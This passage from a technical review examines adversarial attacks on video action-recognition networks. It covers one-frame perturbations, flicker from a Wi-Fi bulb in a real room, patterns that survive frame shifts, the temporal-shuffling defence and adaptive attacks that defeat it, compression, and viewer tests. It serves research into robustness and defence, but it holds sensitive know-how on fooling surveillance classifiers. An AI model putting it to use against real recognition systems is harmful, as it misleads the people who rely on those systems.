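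The limit of 100 iterations is a less likely cause. The few successful flicker attacks on I3D needed 13 iterations on average, compared with 44 for noise. If the limit had cut off many attacks that were about to succeed, the average should be closer to 100. The videos on which flicker succeeded were probably already near a class boundary.

The penalties could also have hindered the one-frame attack. An offset of size a in a single frame adds 2a² to the sum of squared first differences between frames and 6a² to the sum of squared second differences, so its roughness penalty is eight times its thickness penalty. Mu and colleagues don't say whether their one-frame version kept the roughness term, which would have penalised the only shape the attack could take.

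Surprisingly, a single colour offset of three numbers fooled the CNN+LSTM almost as often as separate noise on every pixel of the same frame. A recurrent network carries a change in the first frame forward, whether the change is an offset or noise. The small difference between the two attacks suggests that, on most of the videos where they succeeded, the network was easy to fool with almost any change to the start of the clip.

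### A Wi-Fi bulb in a real room

Uniform offsets have a practical advantage over pixel noise because a lamp can approximate them. Pony and colleagues put a colour LED bulb in a room, controlled it over Wi-Fi, and pointed a camera at a person performing an action. The camera streamed 25 frames per second to a computer running I3D, which labelled the latest 90 frames twice a second.

The physical attack differs from the digital version in several ways. A bulb can't emit negative light, so the attack sets its normal brightness to about half the maximum and varies it up and down from there. It calibrates the colours because the camera's sensitivity to red, green and blue doesn't match the bulb's output, and each of the bulb's colours also registers in the camera's other channels. The pattern is smoother because the bulb takes time to change. It is also trained with random time shifts because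 the attacker doesn't know when the network's clip begins.

They tested a scene-based version and a universal version. For the scene-based version, they filmed the room without the attack, computed a pattern for that recording, and played it while someone performed the same action in a similar scene, with different clothes and in a different position. In their example, the network labels ironing correctly until the pattern starts, then the probability of "ironing" falls and that of "drawing" rises. The change is delayed because the 90-frame window (3.6 seconds) has to fill with altered frames, and the prediction recovers with the same delay after the pattern stops. For the universal version, they played one pattern trained on other videos, which requires no knowledge of the room or the action. They say that viewers can see this pattern, and suggest using it where no person is watching or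 where a viewer would take it for ordinary flickering.

The evidence for both versions consists of example videos and, for the ironing scene, a plot of the probabilities. Pony and colleagues report no fooling rate, number of attempts or failures, so the test shows that the attack can work in a room but not how often. The test also has no control with a bulb flickering at random over the same range, comparable to the random-flicker control in the digital experiments. Since random flicker fooled I3D on up to 48.0% of videos in the digital test, some of the effect in the room could come from flicker in general rather than the adversarial pattern.

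The calibration also doesn't cover a physical difference between the digital attack and a lamp. The digital attack adds the same amount to every pixel, but a lamp adds light in proportion to what each surface reflects. A wall that reflects 80% of the light changes eight times as much as a jacket that reflects 10%, before the camera's own processing, and surfaces farther from the bulb change less. The network therefore receives a perturbation that depends on the scene and differs from the one the attacker optimised.

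Later accounts have overstated the result. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes the bulb test as the only physical attack on action recognition in recent literature. One of its figure captions gives the bulb a 93% fooling rate against I3D, R3D and MC3, but that is the digital rate on I3D alone.

A follow-up paper, *NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023), used the same two penalties to attack neural video compression and the classifiers applied to its output. In digital tests on videos of hand gestures, patterns made for each video changed the label in 96.3% to 98.1% of cases and produced a chosen label in 92.6% to 95.3%. Universal patterns computed on a different classifier succeeded in 83.3% to 86.1%. These rates may include the roughly 10% of clean videos that the classifiers already got wrong, because Chang and colleagues counted all misclassified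 test videos. For tests with another smart bulb, they reported lower picture quality and larger compressed files, but no classification results.

Making the flicker too fast to see would not hide this kind of attack. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) describes switching LED lamps on and off close to 2,000 times a second, well above the 200 or so that people can perceive. Many camera sensors read an image row by row, so the flicker appears as a pattern of light and dark within each frame. This pattern can fool a face recogniser, but it is not a uniform offset, so it would not reproduce a perturbation optimised as one colour per frame.

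A light attack's success rate can be measured in a real room. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes projecting light patterns with a flashlight and a coloured transparent sheet, filming for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod, and counting the share of frames that the model mislabels. An equivalent test for an action recogniser would measure the share of 90-frame windows it mislabels across many rooms and actions, and compare that with the share under a randomly flickering bulb.

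## What happens when frames are shifted, shuffled or compressed

A perturbation is made for specific positions in the clip, with one change for the first frame the network reads, another for the second, and so on. Attackers on a live video stream rarely know when the network's clip begins, and an error of one frame can matter a lot. The one-frame attack on I3D alters frame 31, where the first filter has its largest weights. If the clip starts one frame later, the altered frame moves to position 30, where the weights are less than a third as large. If the clip starts one frame earlier, the altered frame moves to position 32, which that version of I3D ignores.

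### Patterns that work from any starting point

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) described this problem early and called it the boundary effect. The paper considered a system that labels live video by sliding a 16-frame window along it, and an attacker who has intercepted the stream or put malware on the machine. The attacker may know the window's length but can't predict where each window begins.

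Li and colleagues repeated a 16-frame pattern endlessly. Any 16 consecutive frames then contain the whole pattern, but can start at any point in it, so the pattern has to work under all 16 cyclic shifts. They trained a generator network to produce one, adding a unit that cyclically shifts the pattern before it reaches the classifier. The pattern made C3D mislabel over 80% of clips of the targeted actions on both UCF101 and Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, while most other actions were still labelled correctly. They also tried adding the same noise image to every frame, which no shift can misalign, but this worked on only some videos.

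Pony and colleagues applied the cyclic idea to flicker. For each video at each training step, they shifted the pattern by a random number of frames τ and computed the loss on

$$F\bigl(X_n + \mathrm{Roll}(\delta, \tau)\bigr)$$

where Roll moves every offset τ frames along and wraps the end round to the start. They drew random shifts in the test as well.

| Universal flicker on I3D | Fooling rate | Mean offset | Mean change between frames |
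|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the clip | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Randomly shifted | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

The drop of ten percentage points understates the attacker's loss, because the shifted pattern is also stronger, with a mean offset of about 46 steps on the 0–255 scale instead of 40. It also changes less from frame to frame, which should make it less sensitive to shifts. If the offsets follow a smooth wave with a cycle of P frames, sliding the wave by one frame changes it by 2 sin(π/P) times its own size. That factor is 2 for a pattern that reverses every frame, because the shift flips the sign of every offset, but only 0.39 for a 16-frame cycle. The 83.1% is an average over shifts, so some starting points may be much worse for the attacker.

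Hwang and colleagues avoided training on shifts by using the fact that weak frames in I3D and SlowFast are four frames apart. An attacker who alters four frames whose numbers leave remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 0 when divided by four will always hit a weak frame. Their example alters frames 1, 10, 19 and 24 and repeats this every 32 frames. The table shows where the altered frames land in I3D, whose weak positions are 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31.

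| Clip starts at frame | Positions of the altered frames | Weak position hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 10, 19, 24 | 19 |
| 2 | 9, 18, 23, 32 | 23 |
| 3 | 8, 17, 22, 31 | 31 |
| 4 | 7, 16, 21, 30 | 7 |

A universal perturbation computed from 1,000 videos had a fooling rate above 70% in every case tested. The rate exceeded 90% when the attacker could place the same kind of perturbation on the weakest frame. Without that control, the altered frame can land on any of the eight weak positions, which are not equally weak, and this probably explains part of the gap.

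The scheme assumes that the network reads consecutive frames. Many setups read every second frame, and a clip that starts at frame 1 would contain altered frames 1, 19, 33 and 51, at positions 1, 10, 17 and 26. None of these positions is weak in I3D. An attacker who knows the interval can fix this by altering one frame for each remainder modulo 8, which takes eight altered frames in 64, the same share as before.

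### Averaging gradients over shifts

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, used shifts to fool networks whose weights the attacker doesn't have. (The lead author is Zhipeng Wei, not the Wei of the 2018 sparse attack.) They first measured how much six 3D networks rely on the same frames. One of their methods blanks each frame in turn and ranks the frames by how much the loss rises. Across 400 Kinetics clips, the rankings from different networks were only weakly correlated, so a perturbation that concentrates on the frames one network relies on will often miss those that matter to another.

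Their attack shifts the altered clip by every amount from −L to L frames, computes the gradient for each version, shifts each gradient back into line with the original clip, and takes a weighted average:

$$g = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} w_i\,\mathrm{Roll}\Bigl(\nabla J\bigl(\mathrm{Roll}(X+E,\,i),\,y\bigr),\,-i\Bigr)$$

The gradient-sign step then uses g. Each step takes 2L + 1 gradient computations instead of one. The perturbation fooled networks it was not computed on in 61.56% of cases on Kinetics and 48.60% on UCF101. Because it has to work in several neighbouring slots, it depends less on exact alignment, which mattered for the main defence based on frame order.

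### How little the networks need the order of frames

*Temporal Shuffling* (released in 2021, revised in 2023 and published in *Neural Networks* in 2024) presents a defence by Hwang, two other researchers who worked on the one-frame attack, and two new colleagues. It relies on the observation that recognition networks depend little on frame order, while adversarial perturbations depend on it heavily.

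Hwang and colleagues replaced every frame of a clip with copies of one frame, which removes all motion, and tried each frame in turn. They used the 1,900 Kinetics videos that all four of their networks label correctly, so accuracy on the original clips is 100%. On the frozen clips it was 69.1% for I3D, 69.4% for SlowFast, 62.3% for ir-CSN and 67.4% for X3D. Shuffling all the frames reduced accuracy less than freezing the clip did, and much less than scrambling rows of pixels within the frames.

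Their examples suggest that the remaining accuracy comes partly from objects and backgrounds. The networks recognise a horse-riding video in any frame order, since the horse and the farm are visible throughout. A video of someone eating chips against a wooden wall contains few such clues, and its label often changes when the frames are shuffled. They tested this on artificial videos in which a background, an object or a direction of motion could indicate the class. Shuffling had little effect when the background or the object indicated the class. When only the direction did, accuracy after a full shuffle fell to 28.7%, still more than twice the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight classes. They suggest that short runs of frames (2, 3, 4, for example) sometimes stay in order by chance, which keeps some information about direction. On Kinetics, shuffled videos with more such runs were easier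 to classify.

The figures for real videos probably understate how much frame order matters in general. The study used only videos that four networks all label correctly, which favours easy ones, and Kinetics has many classes that a single frame can identify. The study has no results on Something-Something V2, where motion matters more.

### What happens to the noise

For the second observation, the shuffling study attacked all frames with the iterated gradient-sign method at ε = 4. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent.

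| Clip | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, frames in place | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Attacked, then one frame repeated | 61.1 | 60.4 | 52.9 | 45.9 |
| Clean, one frame repeated | 69.1 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 67.4 |
| Same noise on every frame | 17.9 | 27.5 | 26.6 | 8.3 |
| Noise computed for each frame separately | 1.0 | 5.7 | 11.8 | 2.4 |

In the second row, each frame keeps the noise made for it but is in the wrong position in the clip. This undoes most of the attack on the first three networks, whose accuracy comes within about ten points of their accuracy on clean video. In the last row, the attacker computed noise for one frame at a time and then combined the results. This did nearly as well as the full attack, so the noise doesn't need to be optimised jointly across frames to succeed.

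The fourth row points to a gap in the defence. Reordering the frames doesn't change noise that is identical on every frame. Such noise is weaker than ordinary noise, but it still fooled I3D on 82.1% of these videos and X3D on 91.7%. The study doesn't test it against shuffling.

### The shuffling defence

The defence builds a new clip from the attacked one in blocks of h₂ frames. For a block that starts at position t, it picks a random starting frame within h₁ positions of t, excluding t itself, and copies h₂ consecutive frames from there. With h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, the block at position 10 can start from any of frames 6 to 14 except frame 10. If it starts from frame 14, frames 14, 15 and 16 of the attacked clip become frames 10, 11 and 12 of the new one. The network classifies ten clips made this way, and the defence combines the results.

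The source of each block is drawn independently, so some frames appear twice and others disappear, unlike in a true shuffle. For X3D, which takes 16 frames as input, the chosen settings copy one frame at a time from anywhere in the clip. A given altered frame then has a (14/15)¹⁵ chance, or about 36%, of being missing from a version.

The defence does so well against the one-frame attack on I3D because of its settings, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4. Every frame moves by one, two or three positions, never by four, so a frame from one of I3D's weak positions cannot land on another. Hwang and colleagues give this reason for keeping h₁ below 4 for SlowFast. These settings also tune the defence to an attacker who alters a weak frame. If an attacker altered the frame next to a weak one, or one frame in each remainder class, the defence would sometimes move the noise into a weak position.

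These are accuracies in percent without the defence and with it:

| Attack | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 → 97.7 | 100 → 95.9 | 100 → 88.1 | 100 → 90.8 |
| Noise on all frames | 0.3 → 94.1 | 2.3 → 89.1 | 8.3 → 70.3 | 1.8 → 37.6 |
| One frame | 0.4 → 97.7 | 3.3 → 95.4 | 9.9 → 86.5 | 1.7 → 48.3 |
| Flicker | 29.3 → 82.8 | 36.1 → 80.4 | 31.9 → 71.2 | 36.7 → 73.3 |
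| Averaged over random shuffles | 5.5 → 97.6 | 7.9 → 94.8 | 13.2 → 74.3 | 9.2 → 52.2 |

Shuffling recovers far more accuracy under flicker than image denoising did, which fits the finding that a flicker pattern is much less effective when its offsets are reordered. With shuffling, every network is still 15 to 18 points less accurate on flickered videos than on clean ones. Some of that gap presumably comes from the disturbance that any strong flicker causes.

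The shuffling defence works less well for X3D because, as Hwang and colleagues found, perturbations made against this network are nearly as effective when moved to nearby frame positions. An off-the-shelf denoiser protected X3D better, with 74.4% accuracy against noise on all frames and 81.3% against the one-frame attack. Combining 100 shuffled versions instead of ten didn't help X3D and raised the other networks' accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Hwang and colleagues also chose h₁ and h₂ by their accuracy on the same videos and all-frame attack used in the final test, which inflates the reported accuracy against that attack.

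### Attackers who know about the shuffling

The last row of the table, which matters most for security, shows an *expectation over transformation* attack, in which the attacker knows the defence, draws several random shuffles at each step and follows the average gradient. I3D kept 97.6% of its accuracy. According to the study, this is because there are too many possible orders for the attack to cover.

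But the result is suspicious, because the attacker who knew about the shuffling did worse than the one who didn't on all four networks. On I3D, accuracy was 97.6% under the informed attack and 94.1% under the uninformed one, and on X3D it was 52.2% and 37.6%. An attacker who knows the defence can always run the ordinary attack, so a well-built adaptive attack should do at least as well. This one was evidently too weak to measure how well the defence works.

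Later tests support this. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested shuffling on SlowFast and on a non-local network, an I3D with added layers that compare distant positions in the clip. The tests used about 100 videos from each dataset and a perturbation budget of ε = 4. The table gives percentage accuracy with shuffling applied. In the last two attacks, the attacker knows about the defence.

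| Network and dataset | No attack | Gradient-sign noise | Temporal translation | Gradient-sign, adaptive | Averaged over shuffles, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, UCF101 | 95 | 84.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| SlowFast, UCF101 | 93 | 74.2 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Non-local, Kinetics | 96 | 86.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| SlowFast, Kinetics | 92 | 80.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The adaptive attacks shuffle the frames in the forward pass but compute the gradient as if the shuffle had changed nothing. This approximation is crude, and an attacker could avoid it by tracing each gradient back to the frame it came from, since the shuffle just copies frames. Even so, the attacks reduced accuracy to roughly the 4% to 9% that the networks scored under the ordinary attack with no defence. AutoAttack, a standard battery of stronger attacks, reduced accuracy to 3.3%.

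The translation column shows a more serious problem for the defence, because that attacker succeeds by averaging gradients over shifted copies of the clip, without knowing about the shuffling. The attack also worked without the target network's weights. When the attacker computed the noise on one of the two networks and used it on the other, at ε = 16, average accuracy was 32.3% with no defence and 33.3% with shuffling.

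Jiang and colleagues don't give their shuffling settings or say whether they combined ten versions, so they may have tested a weaker form of the defence. That can't account for much of the gap, because their results against the ordinary attack are close to the original ones. They were also promoting a rival defence, which removes noise with a video-generating diffusion model. Their own method has the same warning sign, with higher accuracy under the adaptive gradient-sign attack (100%) than under the ordinary one (94.1%) on the first network in the table. The two conclusions differ in strength, because a successful attack proves that a defence can fail, while a failed attack may just be a poor one.

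The newest evaluation, *FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found similar results when it tested shuffling on C3D at ε = 8. Against the ordinary attack, shuffling restored the correct label for 74% of UCF101 videos and 71% of HMDB51 videos. Against DiffHammer, an adaptive attack designed for defences that use randomness, it restored 6% and 5%. Tang and colleagues call shuffling a form of gradient masking, meaning that it makes useful gradients harder to find but leaves the perturbation in the video. Their own defence, which replaces random pixels with noise and then reconstructs the clip, did best against DiffHammer but reached only 32.0%.

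### Compression

Compressing a video to store or send it also changes its pixels. A typical encoder predicts each block of a frame from nearby pixels or neighbouring frames, splits the prediction error into frequency components, and rounds them, so small components become zero. If the noise is ±4 with random-looking signs on a smooth patch of the picture, its components have a typical size of 4. A rounding step of 16 erases all those below 8, which is about 95% of them. Displacing pixels can change the values along an edge by far more than 4, and the resulting components are much more likely to survive.

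This supports a claim by Mu and colleagues, who found that frames altered only by noise may stop fooling the network after video compression and decompression. They write that DeepSAVA's displaced pixels are well preserved and that the attack "can be immune to short video compression". Neither the paper nor its appendix gives fooling rates, an encoder or a bitrate for this, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

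The nearest measurements are for JPEG, which compresses each frame as a separate picture. Jiang and colleagues applied it to clips with gradient-sign noise on every frame:

| Accuracy under attack | Non-local, UCF101 | SlowFast, UCF101 | Non-local, Kinetics | SlowFast, Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 8.9% | 7.9% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 8.9% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 3.0% |

JPEG compression removed almost none of the attack's effect, even though the attacker had not planned for it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression generally removes added noise. Tang and colleagues found that gradient-sign noise adds a lot of high-frequency detail, which encoders usually round most coarsely, but evidently enough of the noise remains for the attack to work.

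The JPEG result may not apply to sparse attacks. Noise on all 32 frames can push a network far past the point where the label changes, so the attack can still work after compression weakens it. A perturbation in one frame has a smaller margin, particularly if the optimiser has shrunk it until the wrong label only just scores highest. A video encoder also has more ways to remove it than JPEG does, since it can predict the altered frame from its clean neighbours and often compresses some frames more coarsely than others. The result also depends on how strong the JPEG compression was, which *VideoPure* doesn't state.

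Flicker should be the easiest perturbation to preserve under compression, because a uniform tint is the lowest-frequency change a frame can have. The NetFlick experiments are consistent with this, since their patterns still changed the labels of hand-gesture videos after a neural video codec had processed them. A comparable test is missing for noise and displacement in a single frame. It would start both at equal fooling rates, encode them with an ordinary video codec at several bitrates, and count how many videos still get the wrong label.

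## How few frames are enough, and whether people notice

Altering a single frame fooled some networks on almost every video and others on about one video in 17. Much of this range comes from which frame the attacker alters and how the experiment limits the change. The dataset and the scoring method also matter, and a result for one clip may not hold for a whole video.

### One altered frame, side by side

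The table collects fooling rates for attacks that change one frame of a clip. "Both" means noise combined with displaced pixels.

| Attack | Network | Dataset | Frames in clip | Altered frame | Limit on the change | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, noise | CNN+RNN | UCF101 | 40 | 1 | Penalty on size | 59.7% |
| Hwang and colleagues, noise | I3D | Kinetics-400 | 32 | 31 | ε from 2 to 16 | 83% to 100% |
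| Hwang and colleagues, noise | SlowFast | Kinetics-400 | 32 | 29 | ε from 2 to 16 | 73% to 98% |
| Hwang and colleagues, noise | ir-CSN | Kinetics-400 | 32 | 1 | ε from 2 to 16 | 60% to 97% |
| Hwang and colleagues, noise, later study | X3D | Kinetics-400 | 16 | Not stated | Not stated | 98.3% |
| Mu and colleagues, noise | CNN+LSTM | UCF101 | 40 | 1 | 100 steps | 52.77% |
| Mu and colleagues, noise | CNN+LSTM | HMDB51 | 40 | 1 | 100 steps | 95.2% |
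| Mu and colleagues, noise | I3D | UCF101 | 40 | 1 | 100 steps | 10.12% |
| Mu and colleagues, noise | I3D | HMDB51 | 40 | 1 | 100 steps | 5.74% |
| Mu and colleagues, both | CNN+LSTM | UCF101 | 40 | Found by search | 100 steps | 57.22% |
| Mu and colleagues, both | I3D | UCF101 | 40 | Found by search | 100 steps | 99.89% |

Recurrent networks give the most consistent results on UCF101, with fooling rates between 52.77% and 59.7%. The rates are this close even though two groups ran the experiments and one of the attacks displaces pixels and searches for the best frame. The consistency does not extend to HMDB51, where the noise attack also used on UCF101 fooled the CNN+LSTM on 95.2% of videos.

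For I3D, the rates range from 5.74% to 100%. All the low rates come from altering frame 1, and all the high ones come from altering a frame the attacker had identified as weak.

The X3D figure comes from the shuffling study by Hwang and colleagues. They probably used a budget of ε = 8, because their rates on the other three networks are within about a point of the original rates at that budget.

### Why re-runs of the 2018 attack disagree

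Later groups used the ℓ2,1 attack by Wei and colleagues as a baseline, and their results for it differ widely. Hwang and colleagues and Mu and colleagues each re-ran it to show that their own attack was better. *SVASTIN* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did the same for an attack that hides features of a chosen action in a video's fine detail. Its test is harder for the attacker, because an attack counts as a success only if the network gives the chosen label a probability above 90%.

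| Re-run by | Network | Dataset | Frames open to change | Goal | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | I3D | Kinetics-400 | Not stated | Any wrong label | 81% |
| Hwang and colleagues | SlowFast | Kinetics-400 | Not stated | Any wrong label | 72% |
| Hwang and colleagues | ir-CSN | Kinetics-400 | Not stated | Any wrong label | 68% |
| Mu and colleagues | I3D | UCF101 | Frame 1 | Any wrong label | 10.12% |
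| Mu and colleagues | CNN+LSTM | UCF101 | Frame 1 | Any wrong label | 52.77% |
| Pan and colleagues | SlowFast | Kinetics-400 | Not stated | Chosen label | 98.3% |
| Pan and colleagues | SlowFast | UCF101 | Not stated | Chosen label | 94.1% |

The gap on I3D between 81% and 10.12% probably comes mainly from which frames each attack could change. Mu and colleagues confined the attack to frame 1, a poor choice for I3D. Hwang and colleagues do not say how many frames they let the optimiser change, but if it could change any of the 32, the ℓ2,1 penalty would have concentrated the perturbation in the frames with the largest gradients, which are likely to be the weak ones in their I3D.

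The two I3Ds also differ in design and clip length. Nobody has run the same attack on both, so we don't know how much these differences matter. They can't be the full explanation, because the combined attack with the key-frame search fooled the second I3D almost every time.

The dataset's effect varies by network. When Mu and colleagues used the same settings on both datasets, their noise attack's success rate rose by 42 percentage points from UCF101 to HMDB51 on the CNN+LSTM but fell by four on I3D. Kinetics-400 has many similar classes, which should help an attacker who needs only any wrong label, but no re-run separates this effect from the other differences.

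The cap of 100 steps probably also lowered the noise attack's fooling rate, since that rate reached 60% on I3D with 500 steps and an ℓ2,1 limit of 0.1. Mu and colleagues checked the effect of the cap only for the combined attack, whose fooling rate rose from 50% at 30 steps to 52.9% at 100.

Size probably explains much of the difference between the two SlowFast results on Kinetics-400. Both groups took their networks from MMAction2, yet the attack did better at the harder task of producing a chosen label. Pan and colleagues report a mean squared error of 36.91 for it. By comparison, a one-frame attack at ε = 16 can reach at most

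$$\frac{16^2}{32} = 8$$

averaged over a 32-frame clip. The ℓ2,1 attack therefore changed the video at least 4.6 times as much by this measure. Hwang and colleagues don't report the size of the perturbations in their own re-run.

They attribute its weaker results to a design that exploits the LSTM's memory, but a 98.3% rate on SlowFast, which has no recurrent state, makes that doubtful. The penalty weight, the number of steps and the frames the attack could change could all have weakened their version's results.

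In the same experiments, Pan and colleagues compared DeepSAVA with the older ℓ2,1 attack on three networks and two datasets. DeepSAVA did better in four of the six comparisons and tied in one, but on SlowFast with UCF101 it succeeded on 83 of 101 videos, against 95 for the ℓ2,1 attack. DeepSAVA also made the larger change, measured by the ℓ2,1 norm, in four of the six comparisons.

### How the size limit changes the ranking

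To compare the attacks more fairly, Mu and colleagues fixed the allowed change and let each attack run for up to 500 steps. They ran separate comparisons with the change measured by the ℓ2,1 norm and by structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical). The table gives fooling rates in percent for attacks that alter one frame of a UCF101 clip.

| Network and limit | Noise, frame 1 | Both, frame 1 | Both, with search |
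|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, ℓ2,1 of 0.08 | 40.51 | 48.1 | 88.61 |
| I3D, ℓ2,1 of 0.09 | 41.77 | 54.43 | 93.67 |
| I3D, ℓ2,1 of 0.1 | 60 | 58.22 | 91.25 |
| I3D, SSIM of 0.98 | 8.06 | 16.56 | 35.44 |
| I3D, SSIM of 0.96 | 10.1 | 51.9 | 96.20 |
| I3D, SSIM of 0.94 | 12.9 | 66.2 | 97.46 |
| CNN+LSTM, ℓ2,1 of 0.08 | 55.71 | 48.57 | 50 |
| CNN+LSTM, ℓ2,1 of 0.1 | 58.57 | 58.57 | 57.14 |
| CNN+LSTM, SSIM of 0.96 | 50 | 47.14 | 47.14 |
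| CNN+LSTM, SSIM of 0.94 | 52.85 | 52.85 | 52.85 |

At an ℓ2,1 limit of 0.08, DeepSAVA fools I3D on 88.61% of videos, compared with 40.51% for the older attack. Under the 100-step cap, the rates were 99.89% and 10.12%, so the ratio falls from about ten to one to about two to one. Of the remaining 48.1-point gap, adding displacement on frame 1 accounts for 7.6 points, and searching for a better frame accounts for the other 40.5.

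On the CNN+LSTM, the order reverses at the tighter limit of each kind, where the plain noise attack does best. The three attacks perform about equally at the looser limits.

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Mu and colleagues say they selected 200 videos, but most of the I3D rates are multiples of 1/79, and the CNN+LSTM rates are multiples of 1/70. This suggests they counted 79 videos for I3D and 70 for CNN+LSTM, perhaps after removing those the networks already mislabelled. With 79 videos, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. The gap between 40.51% and 48.1% would then be six videos, which could be chance, but the gap between 40.51% and 88.61% would be 38 videos.

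The claim that one frame is enough for I3D doesn't hold for most videos at an SSIM limit of 0.98, where even the attack with the search fails on nearly two thirds of them. Relaxing the limit to 0.96 raises its success rate from 35.44% to 96.20%, so whether one frame is enough depends heavily on how much change viewers would accept in that frame. Mu and colleagues took the ℓ2,1 threshold from a paper on image super-resolution and the SSIM threshold from a study of attacks on still images, not from viewers of these videos.

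### One altered frame when the label averages several clips

Every rate in these tables is for a single short clip, and Pony and colleagues also tested their flicker attack on single clips. Inkawhich and colleagues, working on optical flow, also attacked whole-video labels by altering clip after clip until the average across clips changed.

Like Feichtenhofer and colleagues, Tran and colleagues labelled a whole video by averaging over ten evenly spaced clips. *CA^2ST* (2025) uses fewer clips, five for Kinetics-400 and two for other datasets, with three crops in each case. *Where Do We (Not) Need Temporal Context in Low-Resource Video Task Adaptation?* (2026) averages over three crops of the picture and does not mention averaging over clips.

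The altered frame appears in all three crops of any clip that includes it, although a perturbation computed for one crop may work less well in the others. But the frame usually appears in few of the clips. A ten-second Kinetics video at 30 frames per second has about 300 frames, and ten clips of 32 frames contain 320 frames, counting repeats, so each frame appears in about one clip on average.

Suppose, then, that one clip in ten contains the altered frame. The other nine give the true action a probability of 0.80 and the strongest wrong action 0.05. In the altered clip the attack works very well, and the wrong action gets 0.90 against 0.02 for the true one. The averages are

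$$\text{true: } \frac{9\times 0.80 + 0.02}{10} = 0.722, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{9\times 0.05 + 0.90}{10} = 0.135$$

The attacker has fooled the network on that clip and the video still gets the right label. In general, let d be the true action's average lead in the unaltered clips and a the wrong action's lead in the altered one. With n clips, the video's label changes only if

$$d < \frac{a}{n-1}$$

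In the example, a is 0.88, so using ten clips protects any video on which the unaltered clips lead by more than about 0.10. The required lead rises to 0.22 with five clips and 0.88 with two. With two clips, one altered frame would be enough to fool the model in the example.

Real one-frame attacks may produce less confidence in the wrong label than this one. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, re-ran the attack by Hwang and colleagues and recorded the probability that each network gave to its wrong label. The mean was 0.67 for X3D, 0.42 for CSN and 0.12 for SlowFast, against 0.92 to 0.96 when noise covered every frame. A lead of 0.12 in one clip would overturn a ten-clip average only if the correct label led by less than about 0.013 on average in the other nine. The SlowFast figure needs some caution, because the table gives exactly the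 same mean and spread for the flicker attack on that network.

An attacker who knows how the benchmark samples the video can alter one frame in each of several clips. With the numbers above, altering five clips, or five frames in 300, is enough, since 5 × 0.88 is more than 5 × 0.75. This works only if all five clips get the same wrong label, and an untargeted attack may push different clips towards different labels. The attacker would then need a targeted one-frame attack or a loss computed on the average, and no published work has tested either.

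### What viewers noticed

Most of these papers draw conclusions about whether people can see the changes without testing any viewers. Wei and colleagues show examples and say that viewers can't perceive the change. Mu and colleagues describe their displaced frames as "a little bit shaky" but not obvious, and argue that a frame lasting 0.047 seconds is hard to notice.

Hwang and colleagues ran a viewing test with 15 participants. They made 48 altered videos from four originals, using four budgets (ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16) and three networks. Participants watched the original and the altered version in random order, for three seconds each with a grey screen in between, then said whether they noticed a difference. Some pairs showed the same original twice, which gave a false-alarm rate, the share of identical pairs that people called different.

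People reported seeing the one-frame change in a playing video less often than they reported differences between identical videos, so the test gives no evidence that they could see it, even at ε = 16. They found the change more often when they saw the altered frame as a still image for two seconds, 50 to 60 times as long as it lasts in a video, and increasingly so at higher budgets. They also easily noticed the flicker attack, which Hwang and colleagues re-ran for comparison.

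The test supports a fairly narrow claim. It used only four original videos, and if each participant saw all 48 versions, they saw each scene at least a dozen times. A detection rate below the false-alarm rate probably reflects chance or more cautious answers, because the perturbation can't have made the videos look more alike. Participants could not pause or step through the frames, as a moderator or investigator might with a suspicious clip. The test also did not cover the stronger universal one-frame perturbations.

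The result for flicker appears to contradict Pony and colleagues, who say their attack may be unnoticeable in some cases. Both claims can be true, because a flicker made for one video is far fainter than a universal one. Hwang and colleagues don't report how strong their flicker was, but they attacked networks that read 32 frames, and a shorter clip probably needs larger offsets, as the 16-frame R(2+1)D did. A fair test would show viewers both attacks at equal fooling rates on the same networks, including the 90-frame I3D.

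In the viewing test, people noticed the flicker spread over the whole clip but not the isolated altered frame. This counts against another argument from Pony and colleagues, that people detect an isolated frame more easily because it looks unnatural.

Automatic detectors had more trouble with flicker than people did. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested four detectors on four networks and scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates an attacked video as more suspicious than a clean one (0.5 is guessing). The average AUC was 0.887 for iterated noise on every frame, 0.686 for the one-frame attack and 0.581 for flicker. These detectors compare predictions and don't look for visible artefacts, so a low score is weak evidence of what a person would see. The best detector checks the network's label against CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It scored 0.876 to 0.935 on the one-frame attack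 and 0.870 to 0.906 on flicker, so it detected the two almost equally well.

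## What carries over to video transformers and video-language models

Video transformers and video-language models don't rely on the stacked 3D convolutions whose strides made some of I3D's input frames more vulnerable than others. Attackers can still change these models' outputs, but in the few tests that altered only some of the frames, the effect was much smaller than in the one-frame attacks on classifiers.

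### From video to answer

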